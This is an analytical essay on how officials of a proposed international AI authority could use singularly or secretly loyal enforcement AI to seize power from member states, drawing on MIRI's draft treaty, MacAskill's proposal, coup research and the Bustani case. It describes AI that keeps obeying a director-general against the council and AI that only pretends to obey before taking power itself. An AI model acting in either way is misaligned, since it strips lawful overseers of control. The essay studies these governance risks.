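# AI-enabled seizure of power from inside an international AI authority

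## International AI authorities and what a seizure of power from inside would be

An international AI authority is a body that states would set up by treaty and give binding powers over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such authority exists. Researchers have drafted designs for one, mostly because they expect companies or governments to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) and doubt that any country could manage the danger alone. An authority strong enough to manage it would hold a great deal of power itself, and the people running it might decide to keep that power. Its chief official, or a faction (a small group of officials who act together against the authority's lawful decision-makers), might use AI systems that obey them to take control from the member states. Research on AI and coups has dealt mostly with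 companies and national governments. It leaves largely open whether such officials could succeed and whether the states could ever undo the result.

Designs for an international AI authority are of two types. A restricting authority would limit and monitor AI development without building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A developing authority would build and run the most advanced AI itself, usually as a monopoly. A developing authority would therefore already hold the AI that an official could use to seize power, while someone inside a restricting authority would first have to obtain it.

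### How a treaty organisation works

States create an international organisation by signing a treaty that sets out what they promise one another and which bodies will oversee those promises. In most organisations, all the member states meet periodically in an assembly, while a smaller council of member states meets more often, votes on policy and the budget, and has the main say in choosing the director-general. The director-general runs the staff of inspectors, engineers, lawyers and clerks, and answers to the member states for what the staff do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both work roughly this way.

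International officials do not act for the countries they come from. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the UN's staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Technical agencies have similar rules, since few states would open a sensitive site to an inspector who reported to a rival. But these officials have little material power. Member states pay their salaries, and inspectors enter a country with its government's consent. If a government breaks its promises, the agency's council can condemn it and refer the case to the UN Security Council, but other states carry out any sanctions or air strikes. Members can also withdraw, on ninety days' notice in the case of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A director-general who defied the council of such a body would have no money to pay staff and no means of making any government do anything.

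### A restricting authority: MIRI's draft agreement

A detailed design for a restricting authority comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, outlines the same text.

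The core of the draft is a limit on training, the computation that turns data into a working AI model. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and is monitored, while smaller runs are unrestricted. To help detect cheating, states have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. States also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make powerful AI much cheaper to train.

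The draft's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the director-general and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto staff decisions. The staff make up the Coalition Technical Body, which has divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them, controlling research and gathering information. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and can create and disband divisions. In an emergency, the director-general can also change certain limits for thirty days before the council must agree. The council can recall the director-general, but either government could apparently block this if a recall needs consensus like other decisions.

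These officials would know a great deal but could do much less by themselves. They would hold a register of the world's large chip clusters, renewed every ninety days, with serial numbers where available. They would see the code and data behind every monitored training run and could ask for a copy of the finished model. Under Article XII, however, states are the ones that act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The council reviews each action afterwards. The body would also have no spies. Scher and colleagues argue that an intelligence service of the required strength inside the Coalition Technical Body would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary, since every state would already have strong reasons to watch the others. The IAEA has likewise worked from satellite images and documents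 that its members supplied. The United States and China would each keep their own verification effort, and the staff would have to give both governments everything they learned, unfiltered.

MIRI's draft as written would therefore give an ambitious official little opportunity to seize power, because the two governments on the council would have their own means of monitoring and national governments would keep all the weapons.

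### A developing authority: "Intelsat for AGI"

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill outlines an international authority that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill modelled the authority on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He offers the plan tentatively and concedes that its specifics are almost certainly off.

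Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have industries essential to chip-making. Other countries, including China, could buy a stake later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, would need the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence.

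Votes would follow investment, giving the United States 52 per cent and so the power to decide most matters, while a short list of major decisions would need wider agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over a few questions, while the United States runs the project from day to day, makes the plan more feasible and less prone to bureaucratic paralysis. MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Every founding government would have access to switches that shut down the datacentres and would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with these numbers and enough chips could run the model.

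He designed those checks with a disloyal country in mind, above all the United States. He pays less attention to disloyal officials, although he would have the members forbid AI that is loyal to any single person. His plan includes a board of governors and one or more companies under contract, but doesn't describe a director-general. Someone would still have to run the datacentres. If a contractor's executives did, they would hold the position from which an insider could seize power, whatever their title.

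### Why an authority might acquire enforcement AI

Neither design gives the authority enforcement AI, meaning AI systems that carry out its coercive work, such as surveillance, shutting down computing facilities, cyber operations or the use of force. MIRI's draft leaves military and cyber action to states. MacAskill lists enforcement among the major decisions but doesn't settle who would carry it out, beyond excluding uncooperative countries from AI-related trade. The more alarming scenarios depend on the assumption that an authority would command such systems.

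The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of enforcement. Under MIRI's draft, staff would examine the code of every monitored run, approve every transfer of AI chips and certify the destruction of broken ones. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, a cluster that a well-funded university laboratory might own, so there could be many runs to examine. The work would also grow if some research continued despite the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level. After five such years, the same capability would need 1/243 of the original computation, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller machines in far more places. They would probably need AI to do most of that monitoring.

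The need for speed and the mistrust between states are also reasons to give the authority remote control over chips. The draft proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves, so that fewer inspectors need to visit. If a chip can report remotely on its own use, it would not take much more to let somebody switch it off remotely, and the authority would be the natural body to control the switch. Two nuclear powers might well prefer to have a neutral body disable an illegal datacentre rather than have one of them bomb it on the other's soil.

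An authority that develops AI itself would need hardly any additional means of enforcement, because it would own the most capable AI in existence and could use it for that purpose. MacAskill's treaty text includes a promise to cooperative non-members that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, which is worth promising only if the AI could be used that way.

The record of existing organisations gives reason to doubt that states would give an international AI authority its own armed force. Article 43 of the UN Charter called for members to make agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal, but no state has ever concluded one. Governments have been far more willing to let international bodies carry out inspections than to give them troops. If an AI authority is created, it therefore seems fairly likely to have automated surveillance and a remote shutdown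 power. Giving it its own autonomous weapons would require a much larger break with precedent, perhaps after a war or a near-disaster with AI.

### International AI institutions in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no global body has binding powers over advanced AI. The European Union regulates AI, but only within its own market. The UN has two young AI institutions, neither of which can inspect a datacentre or forbid a training run. Guterres put forward 40 members for the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel assesses evidence and writes an annual report. Governments, companies and scientists discuss that report at the second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN News (2025) described as a forum for exchanging practices and finding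 common approaches. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

Political interest has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). One candidate to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General wants states to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

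Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, made his most specific request at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026; AFP in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He pressed the case at the Security Council the next day (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

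Guterres's call binds no government and has no treaty text behind it. Even if states did everything he asked, the result would be common standards with some independent oversight, far short of the control over the world's chips that MIRI describes or the monopoly that MacAskill describes. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, a separate declaration on AI security, according to President Macron's count in allAfrica, but it creates no authority either. Any claim about how an authority's officials would behave is therefore an inference from proposed designs, organisations with other tasks, and research on other institutions.

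### From a coup to a seizure from inside

The most developed research of that kind is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty (AI openly designed to put the orders of one person or small group above the law), secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the declared principal) and exclusive access (a few people having AI capabilities far beyond those of anyone who might oppose them). The paper is about the takeover of a state, so applying its ideas to a treaty organisation requires a clear definition of a coup.

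Political scientists often use the definition of a coup from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a list of coups around the world since 1950. On their definition, a coup is an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other powerful people inside the state to remove its chief executive from office. It succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. In the article that introduced the list, Powell and Thyne (2011) explain that they count plotters from any elite within the state apparatus, a middle course between scholars who count only soldiers and others who include even mercenaries. The target must be the chief executive, so they did not count the military pressure that forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi in 1959, because Frondizi stayed in office.

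Most of this needs changing when the target is not a state, especially the victim. A coup removes the chief executive, but in an international authority the chief official may be the one seizing power, and the member states lose their right to direct the body. The closer parallel in national politics is the self-coup, as when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru shut down Congress in 1992 with the army's support. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes self-coups because the executive stays in office. It would also wrongly include some events in an authority. If a faction locked the director-general out of the building and then let the council appoint a successor, it would have unseated an executive illegally, but the states would be as much in charge as before.

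The idea of illegality is easier to apply to an international authority. Officials can break its treaty, its staff rules and the valid decisions of its council, even though it has no constitution in the national sense.

The definition of a seizure of power from inside an authority cannot require it to be overt. Scholars who count coups need events that outsiders can see, such as soldiers occupying a television station. Officials who controlled an authority through secretly loyal AI might leave everything looking normal. The council would still meet and vote, but those officials would control the systems that carried out its decisions.

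The seven-day test should also be dropped. A better test is whether the states can regain control of the authority. Holding a capital city for a week is evidence that nobody will rescue the old government, but in an authority whose council meets a few times a year, a week might pass before anyone noticed a seizure. A director-general could also barricade the headquarters for two weeks, passing the seven-day test, and still lose when the host country cut off the electricity.

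With these changes, a seizure from inside means that officials of the authority take lasting control of its powers, against its rules, from the states entitled to direct it. Three conditions must hold together:

1. The people responsible hold office in the authority. Contractors count if the authority has entrusted them with running its systems.
2. They break its rules: the treaty, the staff regulations or valid decisions of the council.
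3. They gain effective control that the states cannot override. If the council dismissed them or ordered a datacentre shut, nobody would carry out the order, and no other means open to the states, such as withholding money, cutting power or sending police or troops, would restore their direction of the body.

The third condition is hard to meet, and it separates a seizure from ordinary misconduct. A director-general who falsified reports, or who refused to leave at the end of a term, would meet the first two conditions but fail the third in any existing organisation. The director-general would also fail it under MIRI's draft without enforcement AI, since the United States and China could ignore the director-general, rely on their own verification and stop funding the authority. The condition could be met if the authority held something the states could not take away by ordinary means, such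 as frontier AI under its officials' sole command or effective control of the chips that governments and their armies depend on.

### Four hard cases

MacAskill's main worry is that a member state will capture the project, with the United States taking full control of the datacentres once AGI has been built. That would break the treaty, and the other founders might be unable to reverse it. It would not be a seizure from inside, because a government would be in command rather than an official. The distinction is less clear if a director-general secretly works for one government. As long as that government could dismiss or disarm its agent, a state has captured the authority, and the other members face a familiar kind of opponent, another state. Once the agent's AI systems would refuse that government's orders too, every state has lost control and it has become a seizure from inside. American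 predominance under the Intelsat plan is neither capture nor seizure, because the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and would win most decisions within the rules.

Emergency powers that are never given back are harder to classify, because they begin lawfully. Under MIRI's draft, a director-general who kept enforcing an emergency limit on the thirty-first day without the council's approval would be breaking the rules from that day on. This would not yet be a seizure, since two great powers can disregard an unauthorised limit on training. Renewal raises a harder problem. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 gave Hitler's government power to make laws for four years, and the Reichstag, which by then contained no opposition, extended it in 1937 and again in 1939. A council that renews a director-general's powers because a refusal would change nothing has not meaningfully consented.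 Consent depends on whether the council could have refused, which an outside observer may find very hard to establish if it never tries.

If the states gradually enlarge the authority's mandate by proper votes, this is not a seizure as long as they can still take the powers back, however large the mandate becomes. Some members may resent it anyway. Amendments to MIRI's draft take effect once the council's members agree, so two governments could extend the authority's powers over every other party to the treaty. The others could do little except recommend something different or leave, and leaving takes a year's notice and means giving up or disabling their large chip clusters. It would be a seizure if officials won new powers by hiding facts from Washington or Beijing, because the staff may not withhold information from either government. Honest growth deserves as much attention, because it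 is the most likely way for an authority to acquire enforcement AI, which a later director-general could then use without having to seize it.

In the last case, the one for which MIRI wrote its draft, AI systems take control for themselves. If no official has seized power, the first condition is not met and the event is an AI takeover. But a seizure from inside can lead to an AI takeover. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be obedient, and might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power itself. In an international authority, the member states might be unable to tell when that change occurred, since at either stage they would see only that the machines had stopped responding to them. The two dangers still call for different precautions, because training AI to follow its operators' orders more reliably makes an AI takeover less likely but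 makes the operators more dangerous.

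## How the heads of international organisations are restrained and removed today

States seldom have to force out the head of an international organisation. In the best-documented case, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, in April 2002. Bustani had refused to resign when the United States demanded it, though he had not tried to seize power, and his opponents then had to find out how they could remove him.

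### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, began a four-year term in May 1997. In May 2000, a year early, the member states renewed it by acclamation, which should have kept him in office until May 2005. The United States had proposed the early renewal, according to a letter from Bustani to Secretary of State Colin Powell in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002).

By January 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that American officials accused him of mismanaging the budget and of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. One official said the last straw was his attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. Bustani replied that money was short because members, including the United States, paid too little and too late.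 He later said the campaign against him had a different cause, which was that inspections in Iraq would have found no chemical weapons and so undermined the case for invading (Star-Advertiser, *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*). John Bolton, the American under-secretary who told him to resign, dismissed that as a fantasy. Trevor Findlay, who ran a verification research centre in London, called the American effort ham-fisted but thought the organisation's management left much to be desired, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

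The Americans first asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil answered that it had no say in the matter. At the end of February they asked him directly to resign, and he refused. In March they put a motion to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, calling on him to resign. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all the council's members, or 28 votes, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. Even if the motion had passed, the council could not have dismissed him.

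The United States then gathered support from a third of the membership, enough to call a special session of the conference, where all 145 member states could vote. Dismissal required two-thirds of members "present and voting", and abstentions did not count as votes. Bustani warned foreign ministers that any government wishing to keep him would have to vote against the motion. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002). The 48 were 87 per cent of the states that voted, but only a third of the membership. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, dismissal would have needed 97 votes.

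Money probably decided some of those votes. The United States owed 22 per cent of the budget, about 12 million euros that year, and had so far paid half. In March its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told Americans on the OPCW's staff that all US funding would stop unless Bustani went, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), an unofficial record by someone sympathetic to neither side, reports these remarks and predicts that the organisation would run out of funds in May or June.

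Bustani left as soon as he lost the vote. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he had told the conference that he was refusing to resign so that all the members, not only the most powerful, would have "the right to oust me". Gee ran the organisation until July, when the conference appointed an Argentine, Rogelio Pfirter. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2002), delivered in October, Pfirter assured the member states that they were the organisation's owners and thanked the United States for an extra $2 million.

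States can therefore remove a director-general who refuses to resign, and they removed Bustani within three months under a treaty with no procedure for dismissal. But Bustani obeyed the vote, so we can learn little from his case about an official who would ignore one. Three months might be far too long if such an official were using the time to take control of an authority's AI. The outcome also depended on the voting rule. China voted to keep Bustani, so he would have stayed if the OPCW had been run by a council of the United States and China acting by consensus, as in MIRI's draft.

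### Why the dismissal was unlawful

Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision and outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the tribunal rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It found that the conference was entitled to meet and discuss the director-general's position, but had given only a vague "lack of confidence" as its reason and had not offered him a hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving, and 50,000 euros for moral injury. Bustani had not asked to be reinstated, and Pfirter remained director-general.

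The judges were mainly concerned with the independence of international officials. They wrote that if the states that appoint a director-general can also dismiss one whenever they like, officials become vulnerable to pressure and political change. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure. A *Casenote* on the judgment questions this reasoning, pointing out that the head of an organisation is more than an employee, which makes it contentious for a court to overrule the states' political decision.

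An international AI authority would need the same independence, since its inspectors would have to report honestly on American and Chinese datacentres. A director-general whom one large contributor could dismiss at will would be tempted to go easy on that contributor. Bustani may have tried to bargain. Mahley told the special session that, two weeks before the vote, Bustani had privately offered to replace Gee with an American chosen by Washington, according to Acronym's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. If that is accurate, the threat of dismissal led Bustani, who spoke eloquently about equal treatment, to offer the strongest member a favour.

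Yet the protection the tribunal wanted takes time. An attempt to take over an authority would plainly be grave misconduct, but somebody would have to prove it, and the accused would be entitled to answer. Stronger safeguards against governments bullying an honest director-general may therefore also delay states from acting against a dishonest one.

### What made the removal work

An organisation with 500 people on its payroll cannot work for long once its members stop paying. Enforcement AI would weaken this means of control somewhat, because an authority with fewer salaries to pay could last longer on its reserves. But its datacentres would still need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, and a restricting authority would have no obvious way to pay for them without its members. A developing authority could sell access to its models, and if it earned enough, a threat to withhold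 contributions would do little to restrain it.

**Premises.** The OPCW has its headquarters in The Hague, and the Netherlands voted for the dismissal. Agreements between international organisations and their hosts usually keep the local police out unless the director-general invites them in. Once the members had put Gee in charge, Gee could have invited the police in. The Netherlands could also have cut off the building's electricity, but neither step was needed. Enforcement AI would weaken the host's position if copies of it ran in several countries, because one government could no longer shut it down alone. The host would be weaker still if the AI could disrupt power grids or police communications.

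Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat's staff answer only to the conference and the council. They had no duty to follow Bustani after his dismissal as director-general, and he could hardly have carried on without them. He had tried to remove his deputy. By his account, every director of finance and administration in the organisation's history had been an American nominated by Washington. To keep paying the inspectors, he would have needed that official to release the money. Enforcement AI threatens control through staff more than any other means of control, because its designers would decide whose orders it followed after a dismissal, and they might have made it obey one person.

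The heads of international organisations are restrained partly by their lack of any armed force. The OPCW's inspectors could not have defended their building against the police. An AI authority with autonomous weapons would have armed force from the start. Even one with only a remote shutdown power could threaten to switch off the chips that a hostile government depended on. If the authority had neither, enforcement AI would change little about this restraint.

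The other means of control depend largely on the staff. A state that cuts off an authority's funding relies on the finance office to notice that the money has run out and stop issuing payments. A host government that wants to enter the building would much prefer that staff let it in.

### Why takeovers have needed many people

A director-general who ignored a dismissal would need other people to ignore it too. Someone planning a national coup has the same problem on a larger scale, because they need people to hold the airport, guard the ministers, run the television station and feed the troops. Any of these people can refuse, and enough refusals will end the attempt.

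*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines what makes officers refuse or obey during a coup. Singh compiled a record of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent some 300 hours interviewing coup participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. An officer who joins the losing side may be shot, and an army that splits evenly may start a civil war, so officers back whoever they expect to win. Earlier writers had tended to treat a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election that the more popular side wins. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the people Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had had little to do with their choice.

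On this account, plotters succeed by convincing others that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the radio station and announce that the whole army is with them, whether or not it is. Generals do better than captains because they can call the other commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone there supports the coup, and expect nobody to object. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of an army could take power this way even if most of the rest opposed it, as long as the opponents did not know how many they were.

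The stronger side can also lose if its leaders come to doubt that their troops will obey. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had the Soviet high command behind them and far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance in Moscow. Yeltsin's supporters spread the word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became unsure that their troops would obey, called off their attack on the parliament and soon gave up.

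Singh probably goes too far in playing down loyalty and conviction, because some people will refuse to join a coup regardless of what they expect others to do. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach gives examples from elsewhere that fit Singh's account less well. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals, but no one of importance would support the rebels after the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station and broadcast their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz notes in *#Reviewing Seizing Power* (The Strategy Bridge) that one of Singh's own Ghanaian cases, a coup attempt in 1967, ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

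Singh's theory may also explain why Bustani's dismissal took effect so smoothly. The vote was public, and the whole staff learned the result at about the same time. Each employee could expect colleagues to take instructions from Gee, so each had good reason to do the same. If the council had dismissed him in secret, or if rival groups of states had recognised different directors-general, the staff would have had to guess whose instructions their colleagues would follow.

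### The arithmetic of refusal

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose that a plot fails if any one of the people it needs refuses, and that each refuses independently with probability 0.1. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰) for a plot that needs 50 people and 73 per cent (0.9³) for a plot that needs three. To give the larger plot the same chance as the smaller one, its leaders would have to find people who each refused with a probability of only about 0.6 per cent.

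The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the assumption of independence is the weaker part of the calculation. If Singh is right, people refuse or obey largely because of what they think the others will do, so their decisions tend to go the same way. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models this formally. A participant gains *b* if the coup succeeds, loses *k* if it fails, and gets nothing by staying out. If *P* is the participant's estimate of the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when *P* × *b* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *k*, or when *P* is greater than *k* / (*b* + *k*). Someone who would lose nine times as much from failure as they would gain from success must be more than 90 per cent sure of winning. Participants judge the government's strength separately, but they are all judging the same government, so if it looks weak to one of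 them it will probably look weak to most, and many will join at once.

The effect on the results can be large even if the average probability of refusal is still 0.1. Suppose that in eight cases out of ten the plotters convince everyone that the plot will succeed, and each person then refuses with probability 0.01. In the other two cases people expect the plot to fail, and each refuses with probability 0.46.

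| How people decide | All 50 go along | All 3 go along |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 73% |
| Partly on shared expectations | 48% | 81% |
| All in the same way | 90% | 90% |

Human refusal is thus a less dependable check than it would be if people decided independently. In the middle row, a plot that needs 50 people has about an even chance. Cutting the number to three less than doubles that chance, whereas under independence it raised the chance about 140-fold. A smaller group helps the plotters most when they have convinced nobody. In those two cases out of ten, a group of 50 has practically no chance of holding together, while a group of three holds together about 16 per cent of the time.

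The assumption that people decide independently is more realistic while a plot is still secret, because those the plotters approach cannot see what others do. Anyone who refuses may also warn the council. Plotters can reduce that risk by approaching only people they trust, which is easier when they need three people than when they need 50. The staff of an international authority might be harder to sway as a group than an army, because they come from many countries and could ask their own governments what was happening.

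The job a person holds can matter more than the number of people involved. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that a coup depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and that extra numbers add nothing by themselves. He also warns against reading too much into the fact that about half of all coups succeed, since plotters act only when the odds seem worth the risk of execution. In an international authority, the most important people would be those who can block an order by refusing to act, such as an engineer who must enter a second key or a finance officer who must release a payment. If enforcement AI took over those few jobs, the check would be gone even if hundreds of other officials remained.

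## AI that obeys a single chain of command

Once enforcement AI takes over the few jobs in which an official could block an order by refusing, that check depends on whose orders the AI's designers told it to follow. If they made it singularly loyal, openly placing the director-general's orders above the law, the director-general could ignore a dismissal for as long as the AI kept running.

Singular loyalty is easy to confuse with good administration. Organisations want a clear chain of command, and AI that obeys a director-general who obeys the council has one. This is a problem only if the AI would keep obeying the director-general after the council had ordered the opposite. Nobody can tell from outside whether it would until the council and the director-general disagree, so a council could work with singularly loyal AI for years without knowing it.

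### Why a director-general would want it

Forethought doesn't expect AI to be singularly loyal by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to make their AI follow the law, and outsiders will examine any system with so much power. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient AI, long before any of them considers a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, insists that it put presidential directives first with minimal legal checks, and succeeds despite resignations and a press outcry.

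The director-general of an international authority could make a more respectable case, beginning with speed. According to MIRI, the draft treaty gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and could exceed four times that limit in five days. A director-general who had to wait for two governments to agree would often act too late.

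Another argument for a single chain of command is that international officials may not take instructions from any government, and an authority's AI presumably shouldn't either. But human staff still answer to the council, and governments sit on the council. An engineer writing the AI's instructions could easily include the ban on national orders and omit the duty to the council, and the AI would then obey only the director-general.

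The United States and China might even accept enforcement AI that obeys a single neutral official, because each fears the other. Neither would want the AI to take orders from its rival, and if every action needed both governments' consent, either could block enforcement against itself. A neutral official might be the second choice of both. This is a guess about how they would bargain, and there is good reason to doubt it, since both governments would send experts to look for the danger that the official could use the AI to seize power.

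Those experts would have less time in a crisis. Forethought expects war, or the threat of it, to push armies into deploying AI before anyone has tested it properly, and thinks heads of state might also bring in AI under emergency powers after a pandemic or a natural disaster. States would probably give an authority powerful enforcement AI only after a scare, so the people drafting its command rules would be in a hurry. They might mean to write better rules later, but under MIRI's draft the council can change policy only by consensus, so a single member that had come to like the makeshift rules could keep them in force.

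Even designers with plenty of time would struggle to specify the right behaviour. Laws, orders, professional norms and ordinary morality often conflict, and the AI may not know enough to judge whether an order is legal. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Without clear guidance on which comes first, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. If a president and a parliament disagree about the law, a court can often decide between them, but MIRI's draft does not include a court. It lets the council arbitrate disputes between governments, but in a dispute with its own director-general the council would be both a party and the judge.

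### Emergency powers and recall in MIRI's draft

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the director-general immediately change three things: the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The only condition is that "inaction poses a security risk", and the draft names nobody else to judge whether it does. After thirty days, the change needs the council's approval. Scher and colleagues count rapid decisions as a benefit of their design. But the text doesn't say that the director-general may only make limits stricter, and it doesn't forbid making the same change again when the thirty days are over.

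The power to change the limit is modest by itself, because governments could ignore the new limit. But if enforcement AI can access the chips remotely, a new limit could take effect in every declared datacentre within minutes.

If a director-general abused this power, the council might not be able to dismiss them. Article III lets the council "recall the Director-General" but sets out no procedure. It also requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, a term the draft doesn't define. Dismissal looks like a proactive decision. If it is, the United States and China must both agree, so China could block a dismissal that the United States wanted.

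The friendly government could block a dismissal without approving of everything the director-general did. It might value an official who sent the toughest inspectors to the other country, or fear that the two governments would never agree on a successor. Enlarging the council, which the draft allows, would make a unanimous vote for dismissal even harder to reach. If each member independently had a 0.8 probability of favouring dismissal, a council of two would dismiss the director-general 64 per cent of the time and a council of five only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, by contrast, Bustani's supporters were too few to block his dismissal.

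This protection has limits. Reappointment also needs consensus, so one friendly government can't secure a second term for the director-general. Until the first term ends, the other government can obstruct a director-general it can't remove by vetoing the staff's decisions one at a time and by withholding its contributions, since the council's members fund the whole organisation. But a veto has no effect unless the staff and their AI systems act on it.

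### Two orders on day ten

Suppose states adopt MIRI's draft and add enforcement AI that can interrupt training runs and switch off chips remotely. On day one the director-general announces that researchers have found a way to train powerful models with much less compute, and lowers the ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The AI starts stopping runs that were legal the day before. On day ten both governments, under pressure from laboratories that had to abandon their work, vote to revoke the change. The director-general calls the revocation invalid and tells the AI to keep enforcing the lower ceiling.

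The director-general can argue that members cannot veto an emergency change during its first thirty days, since under Article III such changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and the passage mentions the veto only in connection with what happens afterwards. The council can point to another clause of the same article, which gives each member a veto over the staff's decisions, and to the commentary, where Scher and colleagues explain that rapid decisions must survive that veto. The council seems to have the better case, because a power of oversight that lapsed in every emergency would be of little use, but a competent lawyer could defend either side.

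If the AI obeys the director-general, it keeps stopping training runs. It does so even after day thirty, when the director-general's own argument no longer applies, because its instructions don't make obedience depend on an argument. The director-general gains control of how much AI training the world may do, and governments have only cruder remedies left, such as cutting off the electricity to the authority's machines.

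If the AI obeys the council, the old ceiling returns on day ten and the two governments gain. The treaty is meant to work roughly this way, but the emergency power is most valuable when the danger comes from an American or Chinese laboratory, and AI that gave way to one member's veto would let either government release its own laboratory from the order. If revocation takes consensus instead, one friendly government can block it, just as it can block the director-general's removal. The AI also has to know what the council decided. If the council's decisions reach it only through the director-general's office, the director-general can withhold the message or call it a forgery, and even AI designed to obey the council will keep enforcing the lower ceiling.

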